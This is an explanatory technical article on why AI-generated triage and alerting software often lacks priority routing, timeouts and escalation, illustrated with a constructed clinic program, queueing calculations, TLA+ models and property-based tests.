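# Missing escalation and urgent-case handling in AI-generated workflow software

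## What escalation logic does, and a small program that lacks it

Triage software sorts incoming cases by how soon someone must deal with them. Ticketing software records each case and assigns it to a person or a team. Alerting software monitors a condition, such as a full disk or a falling blood-oxygen reading, and messages someone when it occurs. Many organisations combine all three in one workflow, in which a case arrives and the software sorts it and notifies someone. When that is not enough, because the case is urgent or has had no response, escalation logic passes it to another person or to someone more senior. The route the case then takes is its escalation path.

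Clinics that monitor patients at home depend on escalation paths. *Remote Patient Monitoring and the Need for a New Care Model*, a narrative review, recommends protocols that set out what staff do at each tier and when a case moves up to the next. Nurses would assess readings that cross a threshold, and physicians would see only the cases that need a diagnosis or a change of treatment. *Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care* reports that about 2% of patients' readings and questionnaires raised a notification, which led to 497 escalations to the medical team. Of the 470 escalations the study analysed, 342 led only to continued monitoring. The other 128 (27.2%) changed the patient's care, and eight of those led to an emergency department visit. Someone who watched this system for an afternoon might never see an escalation, which is one reason a builder could forget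 to include the path.

### From a sentence to a workflow

People who need this sort of software can now ask a language model for it in ordinary language. The model may write a program or assemble a workflow from ready-made steps on an automation platform. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's Concert Workflows assembles a workflow. A model first rewrites the request in technical terms, with some hints about best practice, and a planning step turns it into an ordered list of actions. Search tools then find a ready-made block for each action. Further model calls generate the variables, the main blocks and the blocks inside loops and conditions, and a checker confirms that every block exists and that its inputs have the right type.

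The checker inspects a workflow's structure, so it can pass a workflow that has no branch for an unanswered alert. In tests on 29 real IT requests, one of the six models produced structurally valid workflows in 97.8% of runs. A separate model then judged whether valid workflows did what the user had asked, and the best of the six satisfied 55.2% of the requests. The model with the 97.8% validity rate satisfied 6.9%, and it often produced a single comment saying that the required actions were unavailable. None of the six is a current frontier model, and the study did not count escalation paths.

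ServiceNow, which sells ticketing software, built a similar tool. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard et al., 2025) gives the example of a request to find every incident assigned to a user who has become inactive and reassign it to that user's manager. This is a small piece of escalation, and the user had to ask for it. The researchers scored each generated workflow by its similarity to one reference workflow, so a sensible extra branch for incidents that nobody picks up would lower the score if the reference lacked it. Only five of their 108 test requests from expert users involved a service-level agreement, a promise to respond within a certain time.

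Many people who make such requests are not programmers. *The VIBE-HI framework* describes how "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's 2025 term for leaving the code to a model and not reading it, has spread among clinicians. It warns that clinicians who work this way may be unable to anticipate how their programs will fail. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) proposes three risk tiers for these tools, with team workflow tools in the middle and clinical decision support at the top. A program that sorts patient messages by urgency is roughly on the border between those two tiers.

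### The clinic program

Suppose that a clinic asks a model for "a program that sorts patient messages into urgent and routine and notifies the nurse on duty about the urgent ones". Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* that medical assistants or care coordinators typically read patients' messages first and route them to a physician. The practices with the longest backlogs are often short of these staff. Physicians in that study reviewed 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and judged 165 of them (8.2%) hazardous. The researchers had already removed messages that dealt only with appointments, bills or refills, so the share in a full inbox would be lower.

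The program below is a plausible answer to the clinic's request, written for illustration rather than taken from a model's output. The functions `ask_model`, `send_text` and `nurse_on_duty` stand for services the clinic already has.

```python
# Constructed for illustration; not the output of any model.
import time
queue, routine_folder = [], []

def receive(message):
    answer = ask_model("Is this urgent? Answer yes or no: " + message.text)
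    message.urgent = (answer.strip().lower() == "yes")
    queue.append(message)

def handle_next():
    message = queue.pop(0)          # take the oldest message
    if message.urgent:
        send_text(nurse_on_duty(), message.text)
    else:
        routine_folder.append(message)

def run():
    while True:
        if queue:
            handle_next()
        time.sleep(60)              # wait one minute
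```

When a message arrives, `receive` asks a language model whether it is urgent, stores the answer with the message and puts the message at the back of a queue. Once a minute, `run` takes the message at the front and sends it to the nurse's phone if it is urgent or to a folder that staff read during the day if it is routine.

A patient asks to move Tuesday's appointment to Friday. The model classifies the message as not urgent, the queue is empty, and the message reaches the routine folder within a minute. This is the happy path, the sequence of steps a program follows when every input is valid and every person and service responds. An urgent message also follows the happy path if it arrives on a quiet day and the nurse has her phone in her hand.

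The clinic has just sent out a reminder about flu vaccinations, and forty patients have replied at once. A forty-first writes that her surgical wound is hot and that she cannot stop shivering. The program labels her message urgent within seconds but never uses the label, because `queue.pop(0)` takes whichever message has waited longest. At one message a minute, her message reaches the nurse's phone about forty minutes later. The program lacks priority routing, a rule that serves urgent cases before routine ones. Adding it would take a line or two of code, since the label already exists. Without it, how long urgent cases wait depends on how busy the queue is, which queueing theory can quantify.

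Suppose a man reports chest pain at a quiet time. The program texts the nurse within a minute, but she is with another patient and her phone is on a desk. The program removed the message from its queue before sending the text, so it has no record of an open case and does nothing more. It lacks a timeout, which limits how long the program waits before it must do something else. It also lacks re-escalation, which means sending the unacknowledged alert to the next person and repeating this until someone responds. With both, the program might alert a second nurse after five minutes without a response, and the physician on call after another five.

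The clock on a timeout should stop only when someone acknowledges the case. An acknowledgement is a recorded sign that a named person has taken responsibility, such as when the nurse presses a button marked "I have this" and the program stores her name and the time. A "delivered" receipt shows only that a phone received the text, and a "read" mark shows only that somebody opened it, perhaps by accident or on the way to another emergency. If the program stopped the clock on delivery, the clinic's log would show the case as being handled even if nobody had taken it. In interviews for *CardioAI*, a system for monitoring heart damage from cancer treatment, one clinician named "who's gonna take charge if there's a red flag" as a significant challenge.

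Ordinary error handling would not help the man with chest pain. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of ways to handle exceptions in workflows run by language models, includes a pattern called "Timeout Escalation", which applies when a software tool or service fails to respond in time. In the clinic, every service responded and `send_text` returned no error, but the nurse did not reply. A programmer has to write an explicit rule for that case, and can also state it formally as a property that every run of the program must satisfy.

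When the model cannot classify a message, the program files it as routine and warns no one, which is called a fail-open default. Suppose a patient writes "its doing the thing again same as last time" and the model replies that it cannot tell without knowing what happened last time. The program compares this reply with the word "yes", finds no match and files the message as routine. The comparison is so strict that a message about a heart attack would also be filed as routine if the model replied "Yes." with a full stop. If the model service is down, `ask_model` raises an error, `receive` stops before its last line and the message never enters the queue.

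The program lacks a fallback and a handover to a person. A fallback is what the program does when a step fails, such as a separate branch for any reply other than a plain yes or no. A fallback can still be useless if it moves the message to an "unclassified" folder that no one opens, and patients have been harmed when medical orders went to a queue nobody watched. A handover gives the message to somebody who will read it, under the same timeout as an urgent alert. *SHIELDA* lists "Escalate to Human" as its general fallback. Vague messages are common enough to justify the effort. Basu and colleagues found that 59.1% of their real messages contained colloquial language and 7.8% referred to unstated context. Colloquial language appeared in 19.5% of the scenarios that physicians had scripted.

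All these repairs assume that any label the classifier gives is correct. An urgent message confidently labelled "no" would still go to the routine folder. None of the tools or combinations that Basu and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly identified at least 80% of both the hazardous and the harmless messages. One screening set-up caught 85.5% of the hazards but flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages, and priority routing achieves very little when nearly three quarters of an inbox is marked urgent. Misclassification is a separate fault from a missing escalation path, though it adds to the work that the path must handle.

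A pager for server alerts has the same structure. A monitoring program detects a full disk and messages the engineer on call. It needs an order of priority, a time limit, and a second person to contact in case that engineer sleeps through the message. *Doberman* (2026) describes an alarm system for laboratory experiments that does have an escalation path. If an alarm stays active after repeated messages, its escalation level rises, and the system treats shift staff and experts as separate groups of recipients.

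### Why a simple test passes

A careful user might also ask for a test. The obvious one sends in a clearly urgent message and a clearly routine one. In the version below, a stand-in for `send_text` records each text in a list called `sent`.

```python
def test_triage():
    receive(Message("Crushing chest pain, can't catch my breath"))
    receive(Message("Can I move Tuesday's appointment to Friday?"))
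    handle_next()
    handle_next()
    assert sent == ["Crushing chest pain, can't catch my breath"]
    assert len(routine_folder) == 1
```

The program passes the test because the model labels both messages correctly, so the chest pain message goes to the nurse and the appointment message goes to the folder. The queue never holds more than two messages, and the test skips the one-minute wait, so the order in which the program handles them makes no difference. A stand-in for the phone records the text, so the test doesn't cover a nurse failing to respond. Neither message is ambiguous. Using a different urgent message and a different routine one, or adding ten more clear pairs, would change none of this.

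In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) put coding agents (language models that read, write and run code over many steps) in a comparable position by having them build other AI agents from a written requirement and, for most tasks, two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished products on hidden cases, which covered clauses that were in the requirement but not in the examples. Among products built from scratch, those that scored 90 or more out of 100 during development averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Those agents could at least have read the clauses they missed, whereas the clinic's request has no clause about a nurse who does not answer. Handling that case is an unstated requirement, something the software must do that is missing from the request.

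### What researchers have and have not measured

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI-written triage or alerting software lacks these parts. Nine searches of the preprint server arXiv and two of the medical index PubMed in late 2026 found no study that had models build such software and counted the missing escalation paths. The searches did not cover the general web or the news, so an unpublished audit or a company blog post could exist.

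Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, comes nearest to studying this problem. He gave 150 plain-language requests for construction-safety tools, written in the voices of safety managers, foremen and labourers, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small models that newer ones have since replaced. A judge model graded the 450 resulting Python scripts, and two software developers who graded 90 of them largely agreed with it. Only 16% of the scripts contained error handling, ranging from 3.3% for GPT-4o-Mini to 23.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 31.6% printed a number without indicating whether the situation was safe. However, these scripts are calculators with no queue and nobody to notify, and the error handling Uddin measured, such as catching a mistyped weight, is not escalation. Uddin also told the models to write scripts that run "without human intervention",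 which would discourage any handover to a person.

Other studies count related errors and features. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports 12.6 missing-rule errors, covering rules of any kind, per 100 requests when a model generates a workflow in one go and 5.7 when it works in stages. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) found platform-level error handling in 1,829 of 6,003 public workflows on n8n, an automation platform. *An agentic AI- and n8n automation-powered maternal care framework* describes triage built on that platform, which routes pregnancy-monitoring cases by a priority that a model assigns.

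Two benchmarks test how models handle incomplete requests. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs and let each model question a simulated client before starting work. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, then delivered software that passed every acceptance test in 67% of tasks. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) grade agents partly on whether they raise risks that the request doesn't mention. The best model passed 52.2% of attempts, but every task is built around a point where a frontier model had failed, so the result doesn't measure how often models fail on everyday requests. Neither benchmark reports escalation results separately.

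The rest of the evidence is even more indirect. Audits of AI-written code mostly cover code in general, and any triage software they include is a small part that isn't labeled separately. The case reports of alarms and orders that nobody acted on concern software that people wrote. They can establish how a missing escalation path harms a patient, but not how often a model would omit one. Error handling is a poor proxy for that rate, because a program can catch every exception and still wait forever for the nurse to respond.

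## How long an urgent case waits in a queue without priorities

The clinic program described above left an urgent message waiting about forty minutes behind replies to a flu reminder. Such bursts are rare, but urgent cases are also delayed on ordinary days when staff handle cases in order of arrival. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate the delay from three quantities. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of cases that arrive per hour. The service rate, μ, is the average number that one person can handle per hour when working nonstop. The load, ρ, is λ divided by μ, the share of time that person is busy.

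Suppose one nurse reads and answers every message a clinic receives. On average, nine messages arrive per hour, at random times, and 5% of them are urgent. Each message takes her six minutes on average, but the times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. The load is 0.9, which leaves her free for six minutes per hour on average.

### First in, first out

If the nurse always takes the oldest message, the queue is first-in-first-out. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculate the average wait in such a queue for a radiologist's reading list, and their steps work equally well for the nurse. The chance that she has n messages on hand, counting the one she is reading, is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, which gives an average of ρ/(1 − ρ), or nine messages. Little's law then relates this number to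 time: the average number of messages present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. Nine messages at nine per hour means that each stays for an hour. The nurse spends six of those minutes on the message itself, and the rest is waiting:

W = ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.9 / (10 − 9) hours = 54 minutes

The chance of waiting longer than a time t is ρe^(−(μ − λ)t). For one hour this is 0.9 × e^(−1), or about 33%. Urgent messages have the same chance as any others because the urgent label doesn't affect their place in the queue. Between three and four urgent messages arrive in an eight-hour day, so on these figures about one urgent patient a day waits more than an hour.

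The wait is this long even though the nurse has some time to spare, because messages arrive in clumps and she can't use a quiet spell at ten o'clock to answer messages that will arrive at eleven. The average wait also depends on how much handling times vary. If every message took exactly six minutes, it would fall to 27 minutes. Bursts like the one after the flu reminder would lengthen it.

### Serving urgent cases first

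Now suppose the nurse finishes her current message and then takes the oldest urgent one, turning to routine messages only when no urgent ones are left. This is called non-preemptive priority because a new urgent case does not interrupt work in progress. In the lecture notes *Priority queues*, Virtamo derives the waiting times by adding up the work ahead of a new arrival.

An urgent message first waits for the nurse to finish what she is doing. She is busy 90% of the time, and with exponential handling times a message in progress always has six minutes left on average, so this part, R, comes to 5.4 minutes. The message then waits for any urgent ones ahead of it. By Little's law these add ρ₁W₁, where ρ₁ is the load from urgent messages alone, here 0.045:

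W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, so W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁) = 5.4 / 0.955 ≈ 5.7 minutes

A routine message waits for everything already ahead of it and also for the urgent messages that arrive in the meantime:

W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)) = 5.4 / (0.955 × 0.1) ≈ 56.5 minutes

Cobham published the general formula in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), using the example of urgent messages sent before routine ones on a crowded communication channel.

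The average wait over all messages is 0.05 × 5.7 + 0.95 × 56.5, which is still 54 minutes. Kleinrock's conservation theorem implies that giving one group priority cannot change the overall average wait if both groups take equally long to handle on average. On average, urgent patients wait about 48 minutes less, and routine patients wait two and a half minutes more.

The gain depends heavily on how busy the nurse is. The table shows the same calculation for other arrival rates, with 5% of messages urgent throughout.

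| Messages per hour | Load | Average wait, first-in-first-out | Urgent, with priority | Routine, with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 min | 3.1 min | 6.2 min |
| 8 | 0.80 | 24 min | 5.0 min | 25.0 min |
| 9 | 0.90 | 54 min | 5.7 min | 56.5 min |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 114 min | 6.0 min | 119.7 min |

*The M/G/1 priority system*, another set of lecture notes, gives the same first-in-first-out waits of 1, 4, 9 and 19 times the average handling time. At five messages an hour, priority routing saves an urgent patient only three minutes, so a clinic that tested its new program on a quiet afternoon would hardly notice that the priority rule was missing.

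### When the labels are wrong

The figure of 5.7 minutes assumes that every label is correct. If an over-cautious classifier marks half of all messages urgent, the load from those messages rises to 0.45, and they wait 5.4 / 0.55, or about 10 minutes. The rest wait about 98 minutes. An urgent message that the classifier marks routine also waits that long, which is 44 minutes longer than it would wait with no priorities.

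To find the average wait for urgent cases, Thompson and colleagues weight the two waits by the classifier's sensitivity, the share of urgent cases that it catches. With half of all messages marked urgent and a sensitivity of 95%, the average is about 14 minutes. That is far better than 54 minutes, but one urgent patient in twenty still waits 98. A classifier that marked half the messages at random would catch half the urgent ones, and the average wait for urgent cases would again be 54 minutes. Priority routing therefore shortens that average only if the classifier marks a larger share of urgent messages than of all messages.

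If the example clinic's classifier had the same rates as Basu and colleagues' screening set-up, which caught 85.5% of hazards and flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages, an urgent message would wait about 16 minutes when caught and about 157 minutes when missed. Even this classifier would make the average wait for urgent messages shorter than in a plain queue, at 36 minutes, but it would make the missed patients wait longer.

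Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have modelled the same trade-off in radiology, where the agency has cleared more than 87 AI devices that move suspicious scans up the reading list. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated one radiologist who takes 30 minutes per scan at a load of 0.8. One device checked for strokes caused by a blocked large vessel, but no device checked for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain. The time saved for patients with blocked vessels peaked when the device wrongly flagged about 20% of the other scans it examined. At that point, patients with bleeds waited less than about 15 minutes longer. With more false alarms, the saving shrank and the delay for patients with bleeds grew to about 50 minutes.

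In another simulation, the researchers added a second device, for subdural haemorrhage, and a third condition that neither device was built to find. Patients with the third condition waited much longer than they would have in a plain queue, although the researchers had ranked it as more urgent than subdural haemorrhage. The simulations agreed closely with the formulas, but nobody has yet checked the multi-device model against a working hospital. For message triage, the model implies that a classifier can accurately identify the emergencies it was built to find and still make other emergencies wait longer.

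Errors of this kind received little attention for decades. Li and Glazebrook (2011) knew of only two earlier studies of priority queues with misclassified cases. Van der Zee and Theil wrote the first, *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (1961), and recommended a third, "mixed" group for cases that nobody can classify with confidence. In the example clinic, this group could come between the urgent and routine messages. If 10% of messages went into it, they would wait about 6.5 minutes, urgent ones would still wait 5.7, and routine ones would wait about 62. Putting a message such as "its doing the thing again" in this group instead of the routine folder would therefore add little delay for other messages.

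### Starvation and ageing

Strict priority can also leave a case waiting indefinitely, which is known as starvation. Suppose twelve messages arrive each hour and the nurse can still handle only ten. Urgent messages, at 5% of the total, wait a little over six minutes, while the routine backlog grows by two an hour while the overload lasts. If the classifier marked 90% of the twelve as urgent, those alone would exceed her capacity, and she would soon stop opening routine messages, including any urgent ones the classifier had missed. *Autellix* (2025), a system that schedules the work of AI agents, includes a safeguard against starvation because sorting calls into fixed priority levels starves long, low-priority programs.

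The usual remedy is ageing, in which a case's priority rises as it waits. *A multi-class multi-server accumulating priority queue with application to health care* (Sharif, Stanford and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to Kleinrock in 1964. In the version that Stanford and Taylor analyse, a free server takes the case with the most accumulated priority. If urgent messages gain ten points a minute and routine ones gain one, a routine message that has waited 100 minutes outranks an urgent one that has just arrived, but the urgent one overtakes it about eleven minutes later.

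Ageing moves misfiled messages towards the front of the queue, but somewhat delays correctly labelled urgent ones. If twelve messages arrive each hour and one person handles ten, the backlog grows under any queue rule, and only a second person can shrink it. Ageing therefore can't replace an escalation path, which would bring that person in.

### Priority inversion

An urgent task can also be first in line and still wait because a less urgent task is using something it needs. Engineers call this priority inversion. In 1997, it caused NASA's Pathfinder lander on Mars to reset its computer repeatedly, and each reset postponed the rest of that day's work to the next day. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) is a first-hand account by the leader of the mission's software team.

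Pathfinder had one processor, and a task could interrupt any task of lower priority. A high-priority task distributed data from the instruments and had to finish within each cycle of an eighth of a second. It shared a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a piece of data, with a low-priority task that handled weather readings. On Mars, the weather task took the lock, and several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock. The data task then needed the lock and had to wait. The medium-priority tasks did not need the lock, so they kept running and prevented the weather task from finishing. When the next cycle was due, another task found that the data task had not finished and reset the computer.

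Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky had described this pattern and a solution in *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (1990). Under priority inheritance, a task that blocks a more urgent one temporarily takes on its priority. The weather task would have run ahead of the medium-priority tasks, released the lock and returned to its normal priority. The urgent task still waits, but each lower-priority task can delay it for at most one stretch of work done while holding a lock. The basic method does not prevent deadlock, in which two tasks each hold a lock that the other needs.

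Pathfinder's operating system offered priority inheritance, but its supplier had left it off by default in this part of the code to save time. The team switched it on, and the resets stopped. Reeves writes that nobody had decided against the protection: "We just missed it." The engineers had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it. Their tests before launch covered data rates only up to what they considered the best case, and the rates on Mars were higher. Once they ran the same activities repeatedly in the laboratory, the fault reappeared in less than 18 hours.

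Ordinary workflow software can produce a simpler version. In an invented example, an automation platform has five workers, the processes that run its jobs. At 9:00 someone sends a newsletter to 20,000 people, and each worker takes 4,000 addresses, which keeps it busy for twenty minutes. At 9:02 a patient alert arrives. The platform has priority routing and puts the alert at the head of the queue, but the alert still waits eighteen minutes because every worker is busy. Priority inheritance would not help, because nothing is interrupting the newsletter jobs and a higher priority would not make them shorter.

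The builder could reserve one worker for alerts or send the newsletter in small batches. At the same speed, a batch of 50 addresses takes fifteen seconds, so an alert would wait no longer than that. Virtamo describes the same technique in data networks, splitting long transmissions so that urgent traffic can go between the pieces. A test that sent one alert through an idle system would pass even if the builder made neither change.

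### Whether code generators choose plain queues

A language model asked for triage software might write a plain first-in-first-out list, as in the constructed clinic program. This would follow a common human practice. Thompson and colleagues treat first-in-first-out reading as the standard of care for radiologists who have no triage device.

The claim that code generators default to plain queues is untested. A search of arXiv in late 2026 found no study of which scheduling rule a model chooses when the request says only that some messages are urgent. The closest study is *ALLSTaR* (2025), which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that newer ones have long since replaced, to turn published scheduling algorithms for mobile phone networks into code, five times each. After one round of testing, the model had correctly reproduced every algorithm that ignores service-quality targets. Its code for some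 of the others contained errors, such as failing to store past values that a later calculation needed. These results only cover how well a model implements a scheduling rule that somebody has already chosen.

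## Stating escalation as a rule about time, and testing it

Priority routing gets a text about chest pain onto the nurse's phone within minutes, but the text can still go unread all afternoon. Before anyone can test whether the program handles that case, someone has to write down what should happen to an urgent alert, precisely enough to tell whether a given run of the program complies.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided such requirements into safety properties, which require that something not happen, and liveness properties, which require that something happen. "Safety" here does not mean protecting people. In Lamport's example, one process fills a buffer and another empties it. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. For the clinic, "the program never closes an urgent alert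 that nobody has acknowledged" is a safety property. A program that never ran would satisfy it, so the clinic also needs a liveness property, such as "someone eventually acknowledges every urgent alert".

First-come-first-served is also a safety property, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) lists it as an example. It forbids serving a request while an earlier one still waits. The clinic's original queue satisfies this property, which is why the woman with the infected wound waited forty minutes. A proof that the queue follows this rule would therefore not show that urgent patients are seen in time.

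### Why no test can refute "eventually"

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment". For a single alert, the liveness property is:

G (raised → F acknowledged)

In words, whenever the program raises the alert, someone acknowledges it then or later. The clinic wants this to hold for each alert separately.

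Alpern and Schneider treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If a run violates a safety property, it reaches a point after which no continuation could undo the violation. A liveness property has no such point, because every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. Suppose a test raises an alert at 9:00 and watches until 17:00 without a response. The nurse could still acknowledge the alert at 17:01, so those eight hours do not contradict the rule, and neither would a week without a response.

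A finite run can't prove the rule either. If the nurse responds after two minutes, the run confirms that one alert was answered, but the next may still go unanswered. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the term "guarantee property" for something a finite run can confirm, such as the response to a single alert. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) discuss the same rule with requests and grants in place of alerts and acknowledgements. They show that no monitor, meaning software that watches a running system, can ever deliver a reliable verdict on this rule.

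### Adding a deadline

The clinic can replace "eventually" with a time limit, and give the program an alternative when nobody responds:

G (notified → F≤15 (acknowledged ∨ passed on))

Within 15 minutes of each notification, someone must acknowledge the alert or the program must pass it to the next person. Passing it on creates a new notification, which starts another 15 minutes. A test can show that a program breaks this version of the rule. If the program texts the nurse at 9:00 and by 9:15 nobody has acknowledged the alert and the program hasn't texted the next person, it has broken the rule, whatever happens later. The time limit makes the rule a safety property, even though the rule still requires something to happen.

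A rule of this form is called bounded response. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, pointed out that it has many characteristics of a safety property, provided that time keeps moving. If the clock stopped at 9:14, the deadline would never arrive. Similarly, a program that crashes at 9:14 stops checking its deadlines, so a monitor for missed alerts should run on a different machine.

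Amara and colleagues give a general way to recognise timed rules whose violations a monitor can detect. They rewrite "always" as "not eventually not", then count the negations that apply to each "eventually" without a deadline. If every count is odd, a monitor can detect any violation. (Their version covers "until", a more general operator.) The clinic's first rule becomes ¬F(raised ∧ ¬F acknowledged), where F means "eventually". The outer F has one negation and the inner F has two, so the rule does not qualify. In the second rule, the inner "eventually" has a 15-minute limit and is not counted. The outer one has a single negation, so the rule qualifies.

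### The clinic alert as a state machine

A model checker automatically explores every reachable state of a simplified model of a program. Suppose the clinic has added priority routing and an "I have this" button, but no timeout. An urgent alert is then in one of three states: new, sent or acknowledged. The model below is in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several things happen at once. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the users of TLA+.

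```
\* Constructed for illustration.
VARIABLE alert
Init        == alert = "new"
Send        == alert = "new"  /\ alert' = "sent"
Acknowledge == alert = "sent" /\ alert' = "acknowledged"
Wait        == alert' = alert
Next        == Send \/ Acknowledge \/ Wait
Spec        == Init /\ [][Next]_alert /\ WF_alert(Send)
Rule        == (alert = "new") ~> (alert = "acknowledged")
```

The possible steps are `Send`, `Acknowledge` and `Wait`. Each is defined by the state before it and the state after it, which is marked with a prime. The program performs `Send`, the nurse performs `Acknowledge`, and `Wait` lets a minute pass with no change. `Rule` is the version without a deadline, and `~>` means "leads to".

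TLC, the model checker for TLA+, would reject this model and print a run that breaks the rule, in which the program sends the text and the alert then stays in "sent" forever. This is what happened to the man with chest pain whose nurse left her phone on a desk. A tester could never watch the whole infinite run, but TLC can find it by searching the three states for a loop that the run can enter and never leave. `Wait` creates such a loop at "sent".

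The 15-minute rule is simpler to check because it is a safety property. *Reactive Safety* (2011) describes checking safety as a plain reachability search, whereas liveness needs a more complicated nested search. The model needs one more variable to count the minutes since the last text. The checker then looks for a state where the count exceeds 15 and the alert is still open. Without a timeout, it reaches that state after one `Send` and sixteen `Wait` steps.

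### Assuming that the nurse will answer

The last part of `Spec`, `WF_alert(Send)`, is a fairness assumption: if the `Send` step stays possible, the program will eventually take it. Without this assumption, the checker could return a less interesting failure in which the alert stays "new" because the program never sends the text. Lamport explained the need for such assumptions in 1977. In his model, any process may take the next step, so there are runs in which the same process takes every step. Those runs have to be excluded to prove a liveness property, but not to prove a safety property. The assumption is reasonable for software because a working computer does not postpone a ready step forever.

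Someone who wants the other failure to go away can extend the same line:

```
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_alert /\ WF_alert(Send) /\ WF_alert(Acknowledge)
```

TLC now reports no errors, but the clinic's program hasn't changed and still has no timeout. The new term assumes that a nurse with an open alert eventually presses the button, which is most of what the check was supposed to establish. This excludes the one run that mattered, in which the nurse never presses it.

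This is easy to miss in review because the two fairness terms look alike and the first is legitimate. Lamport's argument concerns processes inside a computer, and it gives no reason to expect the same of a nurse who may be asleep or with another patient. A modeller should assume fairness only for steps that the program takes. To check an existing model, one can delete every fairness assumption about a person and rerun the model. If the result changes from pass to fail, the design depends on somebody answering.

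A design with a timeout satisfies the 15-minute rule without any assumption about people, because the program can always pass the alert on. Ordinary tests can also rely on an assumption about people. If a stand-in for the nurse acknowledges every text at once, the test assumes that she always answers, and a program without a timeout will pass.

### When nobody is left to notify

The 15-minute rule works only while there is another person on the list to contact. Suppose the clinic's program texts a nurse at 9:00, a second nurse at 9:15 and the physician on call at 9:30. If none of them has responded by 9:45, the program has nobody left to text.

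The simplest repair is to start again with the first nurse. That satisfies the rule, but if all three phones were switched off, the program could repeat the list for days without breaking it. Adding more people or more rounds cannot guarantee that someone responds, because the program controls only its own steps. The clinic therefore needs a second deadline with an action the program can carry out by itself. For example, within 45 minutes of the original alert, either someone acknowledges it or the program tells the patient that nobody has read the message and gives the number for emergency services.

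Writing the rule down also shows the total delay, which is the time limit multiplied by the number of people on the list. Forty-five minutes is far too long for a patient with chest pain to wait. With a limit of five minutes per person, the patient would hear back after fifteen minutes.

### A property-based test with a simulated clock

A model can differ from the code that the clinic runs. Property-based testing runs the code itself on many automatically generated inputs and checks a general rule each time. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that produces valid inputs and an oracle that decides whether the program's behaviour on each one is acceptable. Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, draws 100 inputs by default. When one fails, it searches for a smaller input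 that still fails.

For a sorting function, an input is a list of numbers. For the alert program, it is a sequence of events.

```python
# Constructed for illustration; AlertProgram is the code under test.
from hypothesis import given, settings, strategies as st

event = st.one_of(st.just("raise"), st.just("acknowledge"), st.integers(1, 20))

@settings(max_examples=2000)
@given(st.lists(event, max_size=60))
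def test_no_alert_goes_quiet(events):
    clock = FakeClock()                  # starts at minute 0
    phone = FakePhone(clock)             # records the minute of every text
    program = AlertProgram(clock, phone, ["nurse", "second nurse", "physician"])
    for e in events:
        if e == "raise":
            program.raise_alert()
        elif e == "acknowledge":
            program.acknowledge_all()    # someone takes every open alert
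        else:
            for _ in range(e):           # e minutes pass
                clock.minute += 1
                program.check_timeouts()
        for alert in program.open_alerts():
            assert clock.minute - phone.last_text(alert) <= 15
```

Each event raises an alert, acknowledges all open alerts or moves the clock forward by 1 to 20 minutes. After every event, the last two lines check that each open alert has produced a text within the past 15 minutes. If the program has no timeout, the shortest failing sequence is a raise followed by a 16-minute advance.

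The test has to control the clock because the original clinic program calls `time.sleep(60)`, which waits for a real minute. If each of the 2,000 sequences covered an hour, the test would take nearly twelve weeks. The builder has to rewrite the program so it reads the time from an object the test can replace. The program must also keep a list of open alerts, which the original lacks. Naziri and colleagues found that poor observability of this kind, where a program's output doesn't reveal the behaviour being tested, makes even documented properties hard to test.

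Sequences also have to be long enough. If the program handles the first two timeouts correctly but does nothing after texting the physician, it breaks the rule only at minute 46. No single advance exceeds 20 minutes, so the shortest failing sequence has four events, consisting of a raise and three advances. A generator limited to three events would never find the fault, however many sequences it drew. The steps also have to be large enough. If each advance were only one minute and all three kinds of event were equally likely, the chance of sixteen minutes passing before the next acknowledgement would be one in 65,536. People tend to base example tests on cases they have already seen, so those tests are unlikely to include three people in a row who fail to answer.

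Random sequences can also expose faults that a test with a single alert can't. Suppose the program keeps one timer for all its alerts and restarts it whenever a new alert arrives. If another alert arrives ten minutes after the first, then ten minutes later the first alert has waited twenty minutes without a second text.

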